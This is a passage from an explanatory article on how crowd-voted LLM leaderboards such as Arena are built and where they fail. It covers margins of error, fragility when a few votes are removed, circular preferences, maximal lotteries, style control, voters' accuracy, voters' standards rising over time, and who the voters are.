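These margins of error account only for chance variation in which votes were collected. Chiang and colleagues chose a type of margin that remains valid even if the Bradley-Terry model is only approximately right. In that case, the margin shows how precisely the votes determine the best-fitting scores, but those scores may still describe voters' preferences poorly.

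Since November 2025, Arena has also published a rank spread, the range of ranks that a model could have given everyone's margins of error. The limits are a model's score plus or minus its margin:

- best rank = 1 + the number of other models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit
- worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit

A model's best rank is the one it would have if its true score were at its upper limit and all the other models' scores were at their lower limits. Its worst rank is the one it would have in the reverse case.

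The next table applies the rule to the top ten text models for 31 August to 6 September 2026, as listed in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on Arena's rankings. The spreads count only these ten models, so some models' worst ranks may have been lower on the full leaderboard.

| Rank | Model | Score | Votes | Rank spread among the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5 | 1507 ± 5 | 27,189 | 1–6 |
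| 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (high) | 1505 ± 4 | 72,099 | 1–6 |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1504 ± 11 | 2,906 | 1–10 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.7 (high) | 1502 ± 4 | 60,103 | 1–7 |
| 5 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 1499 ± 10 | 3,240 | 1–10 |
| 6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1498 ± 3 | 76,015 | 2–10 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1494 ± 4 | 61,238 | 3–10 |
| 8 | Gemini 3.8 Flash (high) | 1494 ± 9 | 5,125 | 1–10 |
| 9 | Claude Opus 5 (high) | 1493 ± 5 | 35,174 | 3–10 |
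| 10 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 1492 ± 5 | 24,064 | 4–10 |

Only 15 points separate the first model, Claude Fable 5, from the tenth, Muse Spark 1.1. Under the formula, Claude Fable 5 would win about 52% of votes between the two with ties counted as half, or about 53% of decisive votes if a third were ties. Distinguishing that from an even match would take about 2,000 votes between the two models. Price or speed could easily matter more to someone choosing a model.

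Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 have the same score, but only Gemini's range of plausible ranks includes first place. Gemini has a twelfth as many votes, so its score is less certain. Luck can also inflate a less certain score by more, and a developer can exploit this by testing several variants and releasing the one that scores best.

The rank spread is a cautious measure. The limits for the two Opus 4.6 entries meet at 1501, so the rule doesn't separate them. But their scores differ by 7 points, and if their errors are independent, the margin for that difference is √(4² + 3²) = 5 points, so the difference is probably real. Arena also calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is an even looser standard. By that definition, all ten models are tied, although the score ranges of the first and tenth don't overlap. Some caution is sensible because a few gaps among hundreds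 of models will look significant by chance.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Margins of error cover only random variation. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) worked out the worst case, which is the smallest number of deliberately chosen votes whose removal would change the leader.

Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so the researchers estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the whole ranking. The recalculation confirmed every change of leader they report, but removing even fewer votes might sometimes have produced the same change.

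In an early release of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two votes was enough to swap the first- and second-placed models, both preview versions of GPT-4, and removing three was enough to change which model was fifth. In the two votes that decided first place, the same GPT-4 version had lost to much weaker models, Vicuna-13B (43rd) and StripedHyena-Nous-7B (45th). Upsets like these have the most influence because a vote affects the scores in proportion to how unexpected its result is. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss has 19 times as much effect as a win.

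The researchers ran the same check on other voting platforms and two sports:

| Data | Who or what decided the result | Removals that changed the leader | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | The public | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | The game | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | An LLM judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | The public | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
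| WebDev Arena | The public | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | The public | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | An LLM judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | The match | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-Bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's ranking was the hardest to overturn because experts judged answers to carefully written questions. But MT-Bench had only six models. They also found that a ranking is harder to overturn when the gap in scores is larger, so a larger lead for GPT-4 over Claude-v1 could explain the result by itself. The NBA ranking was almost as fragile as Chatbot Arena's, even though basketball results don't depend on anyone's taste.

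Removing two votes at random would almost never change Chatbot Arena's leader, so the finding doesn't mean that the ranking was mostly noise. A lead that two votes can overturn is also far too small to take seriously. More worryingly, the researchers found some cases in which a platform had a single leader even after allowing for margins of error, but removing a small share of the votes was enough to end that model's sole lead.

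### When one strength is not enough

More votes make scores more precise, but they don't help if a single score can't describe a model's strength. In the Bradley-Terry model, leads add up. If A is 100 points ahead of B, and B is 100 points ahead of C, then A must be 200 points ahead of C and should win 76% of the votes between them. If C wins most of those votes instead, no set of scores can fit all three results.

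Such a circle can arise even when every voter is consistent. Suppose that a third of prompts are for code, a third for letters and a third for recipes. Voters rank the models A, B, C for code, B, C, A for letters, and C, A, B for recipes. Overall, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Bradley-Terry would give all three models the same score and predict even matches, so the scores would not show that voters prefer A for code.

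The ranking can also go wrong when the votes don't form a circle, as *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows. In a version of its example with rounded numbers and 100 votes on each pair, A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and B beats C by 88 to 12. When every pair has the same number of votes, Bradley-Terry ranks the models by total wins. B has 128 wins and A has 120, so B ranks first even though A beats every other model.

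Limited attention could produce results like these. The gap between B and C might be obvious at a glance, while seeing why A is better than C takes careful reading. An even split between two answers may mean that they are equally good, or that one is much better in a way voters rarely notice, but Bradley-Terry treats either case as a sign of equal strength.

Xing also looked for circular patterns in the 57,477 votes that Huang and colleagues used. After ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes were excluded, 15,001 votes remained. Circular patterns made up 4.2% of the variation in the results between pairs. Chance alone would produce about 2.5% on average and would exceed 3.5% only one time in twenty. Some circularity is therefore probably real, but a single strength per model accounts for nearly all the variation. The test covered only 74 of the 496 possible pairs of the 32 models,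 and it cannot show whether the circularity comes from limited attention or from the mixing of different prompts and voters.

Differences between groups of voters can be much larger. *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divided Arena votes by prompt language. For the five model pairs with the most disagreement, two language groups picked at random preferred different models 42% to 47% of the time. For example, Claude Opus 4 Thinking was stronger overall than Gemini 2.0 Flash, but voters who wrote in languages other than English clearly preferred Gemini.

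### Maximal lotteries

Khalaf and colleagues build on a voting method that dispenses with strengths altogether. It starts with a table of margins. The margin of model i against model j is

M(i, j) = (votes for i − votes for j) / (votes for i + votes for j)

This is 1 if i wins every vote, 0 if they are even and −1 if i loses every vote. Pairs that have never met also get 0. For the four-model example, the margins of each row's model against each column's model are:

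| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0 |
| B | −0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| C | −0.60 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.20 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The next step is to choose a lottery, which gives each model a probability of being picked. A lottery's margin against a rival is the average of its models' margins, weighted by their probabilities. The maximal lottery is the one with the best result against its toughest rival:

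choose p to maximise the smallest value, over all rivals j, of Σᵢ pᵢ M(i, j)

One model's win is always another's loss, so there is always a lottery, meaning a random choice among models with set probabilities, whose worst average margin is exactly zero. This means that no single model or other lottery beats it on average. A computer can find such a lottery quickly, even for hundreds of models.

A maximal lottery gives all the probability to a model that beats every other model. In Xing's example, it therefore picks A, whereas Bradley-Terry puts B first. If the wins form a circle, the lottery divides the probability among the models. Suppose A beats B by 80 to 20, B beats C by 60 to 40, and C beats A by 60 to 40. The maximal lottery then picks A 20% of the time, B 20% and C 60%. The lottery's margin against A is 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0, and its margins against B and C are also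 zero. Bradley-Terry would put A first, although C beats it.

If a developer adds an exact copy of a model, the method also leaves the other models' probabilities unchanged, and the two copies share the original's probability. In a Bradley-Terry ranking, an extra copy can affect the scores of unrelated models.

On the public Arena votes, the maximal lottery gave all its probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so circular preferences didn't affect first place. But Gemini did noticeably worse with some language groups than with others. The researchers then calculated a robust lottery, which maximises the result in the group where it is lowest instead of the average result. It divided its probability among four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.

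In a test on a fifth of the votes, which had been set aside, the robust version did better than the ordinary maximal lottery in the worst-served groups and slightly worse in the best-served ones. The ordinary lottery's win rate was about 6 percentage points lower on these votes than on those used to calculate the lottery, while the fully robust version's was only about 2 points lower.

The main drawback of a lottery is that it identifies a small set of winners without showing how the other models compare with one another. The ordinary maximal lottery can also change sharply when the mix of voters changes slightly. The robust version is steadier, but somebody has to decide which groups to protect, and dividing voters by age instead of language could produce different winners.

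Lotteries also make poor use of indirect evidence. In the table of margins, D has no losses because its missing results against A and B count as zero. A lottery that always picks D is therefore maximal, just like one that always picks A. Bradley-Terry uses the results against C to estimate that D is probably weaker than both A and B. This makes it more useful when many pairs have no votes, as long as a single strength per model is a reasonable approximation.

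### A ranking for each prompt

A ranking can also keep the Bradley-Terry formula but give each model a different strength for every prompt. Narrow topics get too few votes to do this with separate leaderboards. Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable ranking for SQL, a database language, would need 3,000 to 5,000 votes. Only 0.6% of Chatbot Arena's prompts were about SQL, so the platform would need 500,000 to 830,000 votes in total.

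They instead trained a language model on up to 1.5 million votes to predict the Bradley-Terry scores of 130 models on a given prompt. Because it learns from votes on similar prompts, it can rank the models even on a new prompt. They used these predictions to build a router, which sends each prompt to the model likely to do best. In January 2025, the router took first place on Chatbot Arena, 25 points ahead of the previous leader. By the formula, it would win about 54% of votes against that model. Arena (2026) released its own router, Max, in February 2026, using more than 5 million votes.

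The rankings behind such a router are predictions by another language model, so they are harder to check than rankings fitted to counted votes. There is also little evidence for each prompt. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calculated rankings for different types of prompt from about 140,000 Arena votes. The margins of error for most models were so wide that many of the apparent differences could be due to chance.

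*Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) combines both ideas by calculating a separate lottery for each prompt or group of users. This allows for circles as well as differences between tasks, but it needs even more data. A voter sees only two models' answers to a prompt, so the method must estimate nearly every margin in that prompt's table from votes on other prompts. Errors in those estimates can change which models win, and the paper's main contribution is a correction that makes the lottery less sensitive to these errors.

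## What wins a vote, and how voters' standards move

A ranking can fit the votes perfectly and still mislead if the voters judged poorly. For example, if a model's answer cites a made-up statute, the vote of a tenant who doesn't notice counts as much as the vote of one who looked it up. Researchers can find out how much this matters by having someone check the same answers carefully and comparing that person's choices with the voters' choices.

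### Crowd votes and expert votes

Chiang and colleagues did this with 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and each of two weaker models. The two experts were graduate students at Berkeley, who judged the answers without seeing the models' names, checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

| | GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B | GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
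|---|---|---|
| Crowd agreed with expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Crowd agreed with expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Experts agreed with each other | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, crowd | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, experts 1 and 2 | 89.4%, 86.9% | 82.5%, 89.4% |

The experts' agreement with each other sets a rough ceiling, since a crowd can hardly agree with an expert more often than another expert does. The experts disagreed on 10% to 20% of battles, mostly because the prompt had no single right answer. The crowd reached the ceiling in the GPT-3.5 battles, agreeing with the experts 78% of the time on average, but fell about 15 points short of it in the Llama battles. Chiang and colleagues attribute the shortfall mostly to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors, though they judge the votes decent overall.

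Much of this agreement could be chance, because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the battles. If one person picks it at random 81% of the time and another 89% of the time, they will agree on about 74% of battles (0.81 × 0.89 + 0.19 × 0.11). The crowd agreed with the first expert on 73% of the Llama battles, which is no better than chance. In the other three comparisons, the crowd's agreement with the experts was 5 to 12 points above chance. The experts agreed with each other only 4 points more often than chance in the GPT-3.5 battles, so pairs this uneven are a poor test of individual votes.

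The crowd and the experts chose the same overall winner, but the crowd gave it a smaller lead. Its win rate against Llama was 81% with the crowd and averaged 88% with the experts, which correspond to leads of about 250 and 350 points on Arena's scale. Careless voting seems to have shrunk the gap without reversing it. That is reassuring for models hundreds of points apart, but much less so for models 10 points apart, where a small shared preference for one style of answer could decide the order.

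People don't always agree with themselves either. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper on how assistants should use what they remember about a user, had ten participants repeat some of their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases, and were less consistent when their first preference had been slight. The sample is small (the margin of error is about 11 points), but some disagreement between voters and experts clearly comes from ordinary indecision.

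### Style control

Length is one of the first things a voter sees. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, a correction for length and three kinds of formatting: headers, bold text and lists. It adds one term for each feature to the Bradley-Terry regression:

P(A beats B) = σ(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here a and b are the logarithms of the two models' strengths, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the total into a probability. Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and each γ is the strength of the link between that difference and winning. For length, the calculation starts with a relative difference:

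(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Answers of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different in length, while answers of 500 and 520 count as almost equal. LMSYS then rescales these differences so that a value of 1 means one standard deviation.

The regression can separate length from strength because the same model writes longer answers to some prompts than to others. If A beats B more often when A's answer is longer, the regression attributes the extra wins to length. The adjusted leaderboard uses only the estimated strengths, a and b, which predict how the models would do if their answers had the same length and formatting.

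LMSYS estimated regression coefficients of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Between two equally strong models, a length difference of one standard deviation raises the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, equivalent to about 43 Arena points. The same difference in lists is equivalent to about 5 points. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because longer answers tend to have more lists.

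The correction moved several well-known models on the August 2024 leaderboard:

| Model | Rank without control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The correction didn't change first place, but Grok-2 mini fell 12 places and GPT-4o mini fell five, while both Claude models rose. The correction was made partly because people wondered why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low.

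In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added tone and emoji to the regression. A language model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers won 64% of battles against neutral ones. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, winning 54%, probably because some users ask a model to insult them. These win rates don't account for which model wrote the answer or how long it was. When the regression accounted for both, every tone's coefficient was less than a fifth of the coefficient for length, and emoji had almost no effect. Controlling for tone and emoji still lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in the ranking, and raised Claude 3.7.

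The effect of style on votes varies between platforms. *SciArena* (2025) reports a length coefficient of 0.141 for its voters, who are researchers, compared with 0.25 for Chatbot Arena and 0.33 for Search Arena, where models answer using web search. The coefficient may be lower for researchers because they read more critically, but they also judge a different kind of answer.

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) held two rounds of voting on models that AI agents had trained. The length coefficient rose from 0.169 in the first round to 0.394 in the second. The coefficients for lists were 0.294 and 0.222, many times Arena's published value. These estimates are rough because the rounds had only about 800 and 1,100 votes, but they suggest that a platform should estimate the coefficients from its own votes instead of borrowing another platform's. According to the same study, style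 control has been the default view on Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. Arena made an exception for its search leaderboard that August because style seemed to affect votes differently there.

### When formatting is part of the answer

Length and formatting often contribute to an answer's quality, but style control treats them as separate from it. A recipe is easier to follow in numbered steps. A letter to a landlord may be longer because it includes the date the boiler broke and a deadline for the repair. If voters prefer the letter for those details, the correction takes away credit the model earned. LMSYS acknowledged this in its announcement, giving the example of a reasoning question, where a worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better.

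In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed 137,293 decisive French-language votes from Compar:IA, where Zilinskas works. They measured each answer as it stood when the person voted, because about 11% of the conversations continued afterwards and the later text would have added formatting the voter had not yet seen.

They used the same type of regression as LMSYS but added measures of language, the most important of which was vocabulary variety. To measure it, they moved a 50-word window along each answer, calculated the share of different words at each position and averaged the results. Simply dividing the number of different words by the total would give long answers lower values, because they inevitably repeat common words.

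The table shows how much a one-standard-deviation difference in each feature changed the odds of winning. The second column comes from the 127,092 battles that had every measurement.

| Feature | Formatting features only | With length and language added |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +3.5% | +3.3% |
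| Code blocks | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | +16.8% |

These effects are modest for any one battle. Between evenly matched models, 16.8% higher odds mean a 54% chance of winning. Vocabulary variety may also reflect content more than elegant prose, since an answer that names specific places, laws or ingredients uses more different words. When the researchers left out capitalised words, a rough way of excluding names, the increase in odds fell to 13.3%.

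On Arena, length mattered far more than bold text: LMSYS's estimates, converted to odds, are +28% for length and +2% for bold. The French figures reverse that order, but they are not directly comparable because Zilinskas and colleagues used the absolute difference in length rather than the relative one. Their measure treats the gap between 500 and 520 tokens the same as the gap between 20 and 40. When they split the data, length raised the odds by 44.6% among shorter answers and only 6.3% among longer ones. French voters may therefore care about length much as Arena's do, mainly when an answer is short enough for an extra paragraph to add something.

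The full correction moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard of 27 July 2026, turning on the site's own style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th.

Some of the French results suggest that voters favored formatting that suited the task and did not simply reward decoration. Code blocks raised the odds of winning by 13.1% on programming requests but lowered them by 6.1% on writing requests. This comparison is exploratory because it relies on a keyword list to sort prompts by task, and the list left about a third of them unclassified.

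Other results fit the idea that formatting sways people who have little other information to judge by. Bold text raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when people voted after one exchange, but by 3.1% when they voted after several. Vocabulary variety had nearly the same effect in both cases. However, people choose whether to continue a conversation, so those who did may have had different tasks or habits.

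If the correction removed only bias, the adjusted ranking should agree better with tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues found no such improvement. The raw ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with Epoch AI's combined index of test results, compared with 0.703 for the formatting-adjusted ranking and 0.635 for the fully adjusted one. Chance could explain these differences, since only 38 models appeared in both the ranking and the index. They recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side.

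Only an experiment, such as showing voters the same answer with and without bold text, could determine how much of the effect is bias. LMSYS said in 2024 that it wanted to run such randomised trials, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for them two years later.

### Position and company

Some influences on votes have nothing to do with answer quality. In votes from converted direct chats, voters favor the left-hand answer and models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with. Since May 2026, Arena has corrected for both preferences as it does for style, by adding a term for each to the regression. The correction applies to the text, vision, search and document leaderboards.

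Position bias is the simpler case. If models are placed on the left or right at random, each benefits about half the time, so the bias makes differences between models harder to detect without favouring any model. The bias also doesn't appear on every platform. On Compar:IA, the first model won 49.94% of decisive votes.

If most people choose one company's models for direct chats, the company bias will give that company's other models an advantage in more battles. The preference may be reasonable. Someone halfway through a long document may prefer a model that continues in the same tone and format, and a model from the same company is more likely to do so. But a leaderboard is supposed to predict how well a model does for people in general, including those who haven't just used another model from the same company.

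### Do voters notice factual errors?

Surge AI judged Arena's voters much more harshly, disagreeing with 52% of the 500 votes it reviewed. In one battle, the voter preferred an answer that equated the size of a 9-inch round cake tin with that of a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. But Surge AI sells ratings by experts, so it benefits if public votes look unreliable. The percentage also depends heavily on which votes were sampled, because careful judges often disagree about two answers of similar quality.

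Independent research supports a milder version of the criticism. In Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* (2025), crowd workers, experts and language models judged answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Having judges rate accuracy separately from other qualities made the language models' ratings more accurate but did not significantly improve the crowd's. The crowd may therefore mainly have struggled to spot the errors, since caring too little about accuracy should have mattered less once accuracy had its own rating.

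People notice many errors when style doesn't distract them. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes pairs of long, nearly identical answers, with some facts altered in one answer of each pair. Annotators called 18% of the comparisons ties and chose the more accurate answer in 77% of the rest. If they chose correctly whenever they spotted an error and guessed otherwise, they spotted one in about 54% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

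*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) is a larger study that uses real votes, from 128,317 English-language battles on Arena. A language model scored each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10, and the researchers estimated how much that score, the answer's style and the identity of the model that wrote it each contributed to the vote. Voters valued accuracy most, though they differed widely in how much weight they gave it.

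That is good evidence against the idea that voters care only about how answers look, but it has limits. The researchers assumed that a less accurate answer is never better, all else being equal, so their model could not have shown a preference for errors. The language model that scored accuracy may also have missed the same mistakes as voters. A second, stronger language model gave the same accuracy rating (low, medium or high) for an estimated 81% of answers, but both models could have missed the same mistakes.

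*Search Arena* (2025) reports that irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as citations that supported the claim beside them (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. The researchers who voted on SciArena, by contrast, preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that people judging answers to research questions preferred fewer citations from a wider range of sources. They also penalised mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list. A reader can spot a missing reference without leaving the page, but has to open a source to see that it's irrelevant.

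### The same models, harsher verdicts

Voters' standards can also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested this in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, using Chatbot Arena's public log from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only battles in which neither model could have changed, because each was either an open-weight model or a dated version that its developer had promised not to alter. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairings of 106 models.

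They compared each pair only with itself. In their regression, every pair has its own starting level, so a pair of weak models can have a high share of "both are bad" votes without affecting the result:

chance of "both are bad" = level for that pair + β × months since May 2023

The estimate of β was 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18. That is a fast rise, given that "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% of the total over the whole period. For 2024 alone, when voters cast 92% of these votes, the estimate was 1.91 points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes both in mid-2023 and in 2024, and the share of "both are bad" votes rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

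The extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for a winner, while the share of ties stayed the same. But when people did choose a winner, they chose much as before:

| Change per month, in percentage points | May 2023 to August 2024 | January to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| One answer wins | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | +0.13 | 0.00 |

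None of the changes in the last two rows is statistically significant. The stronger model's share in 2024 has a margin of error of 1.9 points either way over the whole seven months, while "both are bad" rose by about 14 points. In 2023, however, the stronger model's share fell in the first months, at one point to 9.4 points below its May level, though there were few votes and few models then. The share is also an average, so opposite changes in individual pairs could cancel out.

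### Ruling out other causes

Harder questions seem to explain little of the monthly rise. The log has no prompt text, but it records each prompt's language and length, and has tags for qualities such as complexity and creativity. Allowing for language, subject and difficulty lowered the rise only from 1.71 to 1.63 points a month, and it was still 1.30 on easy English prompts with a single exchange. Prompts could have become harder in ways the tags don't capture, but the researchers calculate that this change would have to be far more important than everything they measured to explain the rise.

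A company can also change a model's settings, such as the limit on answer length, without changing the model itself. But verdicts also became harsher on pairs of open-weight models, by 2.12 points a month, and on pairs whose answers stayed about the same length, by 1.16 points a month. The voting page changed 56 times, but within the periods between changes, verdicts still became harsher by 1.03 points a month.

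New, more critical visitors might also have caused the change, so the researchers followed 24,508 voters over at least a month. These voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month. When the same voter judged the same pair again more than a month later, the rise was 2.30 points a month, although only 11,642 votes allowed this comparison. The log identifies voters by network address, so some "voters" may be several people in one household or office.

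Later newcomers were also harsher. Among first votes on the same pairs, the chance of a "both are bad" vote rose by 1.25 percentage points with each later month of arrival. These voters had no earlier votes on the platform to learn from, so they probably brought higher expectations from using other AI products.

The average model on the platform improved by 245 points over the period. Yet across all battles, voters chose "both are bad" 19.4% of the time at the start and 20.6% at the end, so better models did not leave people more satisfied. The researchers attribute this to people judging an answer against what they have come to expect from AI in general. These expectations seem to rise slowly, because seeing a strong model in one battle didn't make a voter harsher in the next.

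The explanation is plausible but unproven. The models improved almost in a straight line, so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit equally well. The votes also can't show whether people raised their standards or read more carefully and noticed more flaws. If careful reading were the main reason, one might expect the stronger model's share of decisive votes to have risen too.

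### What stays comparable

A voter who chooses "both are bad" is judging the two answers against a personal standard, which can change over time. Absolute judgments like this are therefore hard to compare across years. Relative judgments, in which the voter picks the better answer, largely keep their meaning because a stricter voter can still prefer the same one.

Changes in voters' standards can affect even a ranking if it counts "both are bad" as half a win for each model, as the study's own ratings do. Suppose one model wins two-thirds of the decisive votes against another, and 64% of all votes are decisive. With the rest counted as half a win each, its lead is about 75 rating points. If more voters then choose "both are bad" and decisive votes fall to 50% of the total, the lead shrinks to about 58 points, although the models stay in the same order and the decisive votes split as before.

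The drift is similar enough across models for a platform to correct most of it. The researchers studied 18 unchanged models with at least 10,000 votes each. The share of "both are bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of them, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 percentage points a month. A developer watching only its own model would have concluded that it was getting worse. For each model, the researchers then estimated the general rise each month from battles without that model and subtracted it, which reduced the average trend to 0.19 points a month. Three models still showed a significant rise and one a significant fall.

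For example, suppose people reject a model's answers in 15% of its battles in January and 22% in May. If rejections of unchanged reference models rose by 6 points over the same months, only 1 point of the model's 7-point increase needs another explanation. This correction requires a platform to keep some old models in its battles, which uses up votes on models that few people still want to compare. The researchers suggest that repeating fixed prompts with saved answers would be a stricter check, because otherwise even an unchanged model keeps getting new questions.

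The same problem may affect newer measures of whether an answer is good enough. Frick and colleagues' method, which uses "both are bad" votes to estimate absolute quality, would rate equally good answers differently depending on when people judged them. Agent Arena relies partly on approval clicks and complaints about a single agent, which are also absolute judgments. It scores each agent against the average of all sessions, so a shared rise in standards should mostly cancel out between agents that people use in the same months. But a fall in one agent's raw approval rate from one year to the next could simply mean that its users expected more.

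## Whose judgements are counted

Standards differ between people as well as over time, so a ranking also depends on who votes. Votes can be diverse in their prompts, languages or tasks, or in the voters' backgrounds or values, and one kind of diversity doesn't guarantee another. A thousand programmers from forty countries may ask only about code. A large number of votes doesn't guarantee diversity either. If programmers cast 80% of a platform's first thousand votes and the mix of voters stays the same, they will also cast about 80% of its first ten million.

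Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted by subject the prompts behind 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025. About 30% were about software development and AI. More than 1,000 were bare greetings such as "hi there", and 205 asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". Voters picked a winner in 79% of the comparisons of replies to greetings, although the two replies often hardly differed.

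### Who votes on open platforms

Arena publishes no demographic data with its votes, so Khalaf and colleagues could group voters only by the language of their prompts. They used votes on 23 models in the four most common languages: 26,172 in English, 4,842 in Polish, 3,530 in Russian and 2,565 in Chinese. Polish has nearly twice as many votes as Chinese, although far more people speak Chinese. Language is also a poor guide to nationality, since an engineer in Warsaw may well write in English.

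The large share of programming prompts suggests that developers are overrepresented, but this evidence is indirect because other people ask for code too. Voters also select themselves, first by visiting the site and then by choosing to vote. Most conversations produce no vote, and researchers can't tell from the released votes how voters differ from people who leave without voting.

According to *compar:IA* (2026), users of the French platform Compar:IA also tend to be people already interested in AI or digital tools, and outreach through schools and public institutions reinforces this skew. Visitors to such sites may write short prompts to test the models instead of bringing real tasks.

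### When 60% of voters decide

An unrepresentative set of voters can still produce the right ranking if the missing people would have voted the same way, but the ranking can be wrong when groups disagree.

Suppose 100 people compare models A, B and C. Sixty rank them A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them C, B, A. Everyone votes once on each pair, so A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 60 votes to 40. With the average set at 1,000, the Bradley-Terry model gives A 1,047 points, B 1,000 and C 953.

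Model A leads model C by 94 points, about six times the gap between first and tenth place on Arena's text leaderboard in early September 2026. Yet 40 of the 100 voters think A is the worst of the three models. The scores would be the same if all 100 voters were nearly indifferent and each had a 60% chance of voting for A over B, B over C and A over C, in which case A would be a reasonable choice for everyone.

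A different mix of voters could reverse these scores. If the second group grew from 40% to 60% of voters, C would lead A by 94 points, even if the models and each group's preferences stayed the same.

### A preference that reverses between languages

Arena's votes contain apparent reversals of this kind. Khalaf and colleagues found that people who wrote in English preferred Mistral Medium to Llama 4 Maverick, while people who wrote in Chinese, Polish or Russian preferred Llama. But this result comes from only 127 comparisons in English and 63 in the other three languages combined. Another pair with opposite results, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, had 54 comparisons in English, 17 in Polish, 10 in Russian and 5 in Chinese.

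Chance could easily produce some of these reversals. If two models were equally good in every language, the English votes would still favor one model and the votes in each of the other three languages the other about one time in eight. The 23 models form 253 pairs, and these two are one of the five pairs with the most disagreement. Khalaf and colleagues provide better evidence that some differences between languages are real, since their robust lottery helped the worst-served language groups even on votes they had set aside.

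Even a real reversal could have causes other than a difference in taste. A model may write worse Polish than English, and Polish speakers may give models different tasks.

### HUMAINE

Organisers can compare groups of people directly only if they know who is voting. Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for research, runs an evaluation called HUMAINE to make such comparisons. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports results from 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain, who compared 28 models.

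Prolific recruited separately for 22 groups, defined by country together with age, ethnicity or political affiliation. A participant chose a topic and sent each message to two unnamed models at once, for at least three exchanges. The participant then picked the better model or declared a tie on five questions:

- how well it did the task and reasoned
- how well it communicated
- how smoothly it adapted to the conversation
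- how trustworthy, ethical and safe it seemed
- which model was better overall

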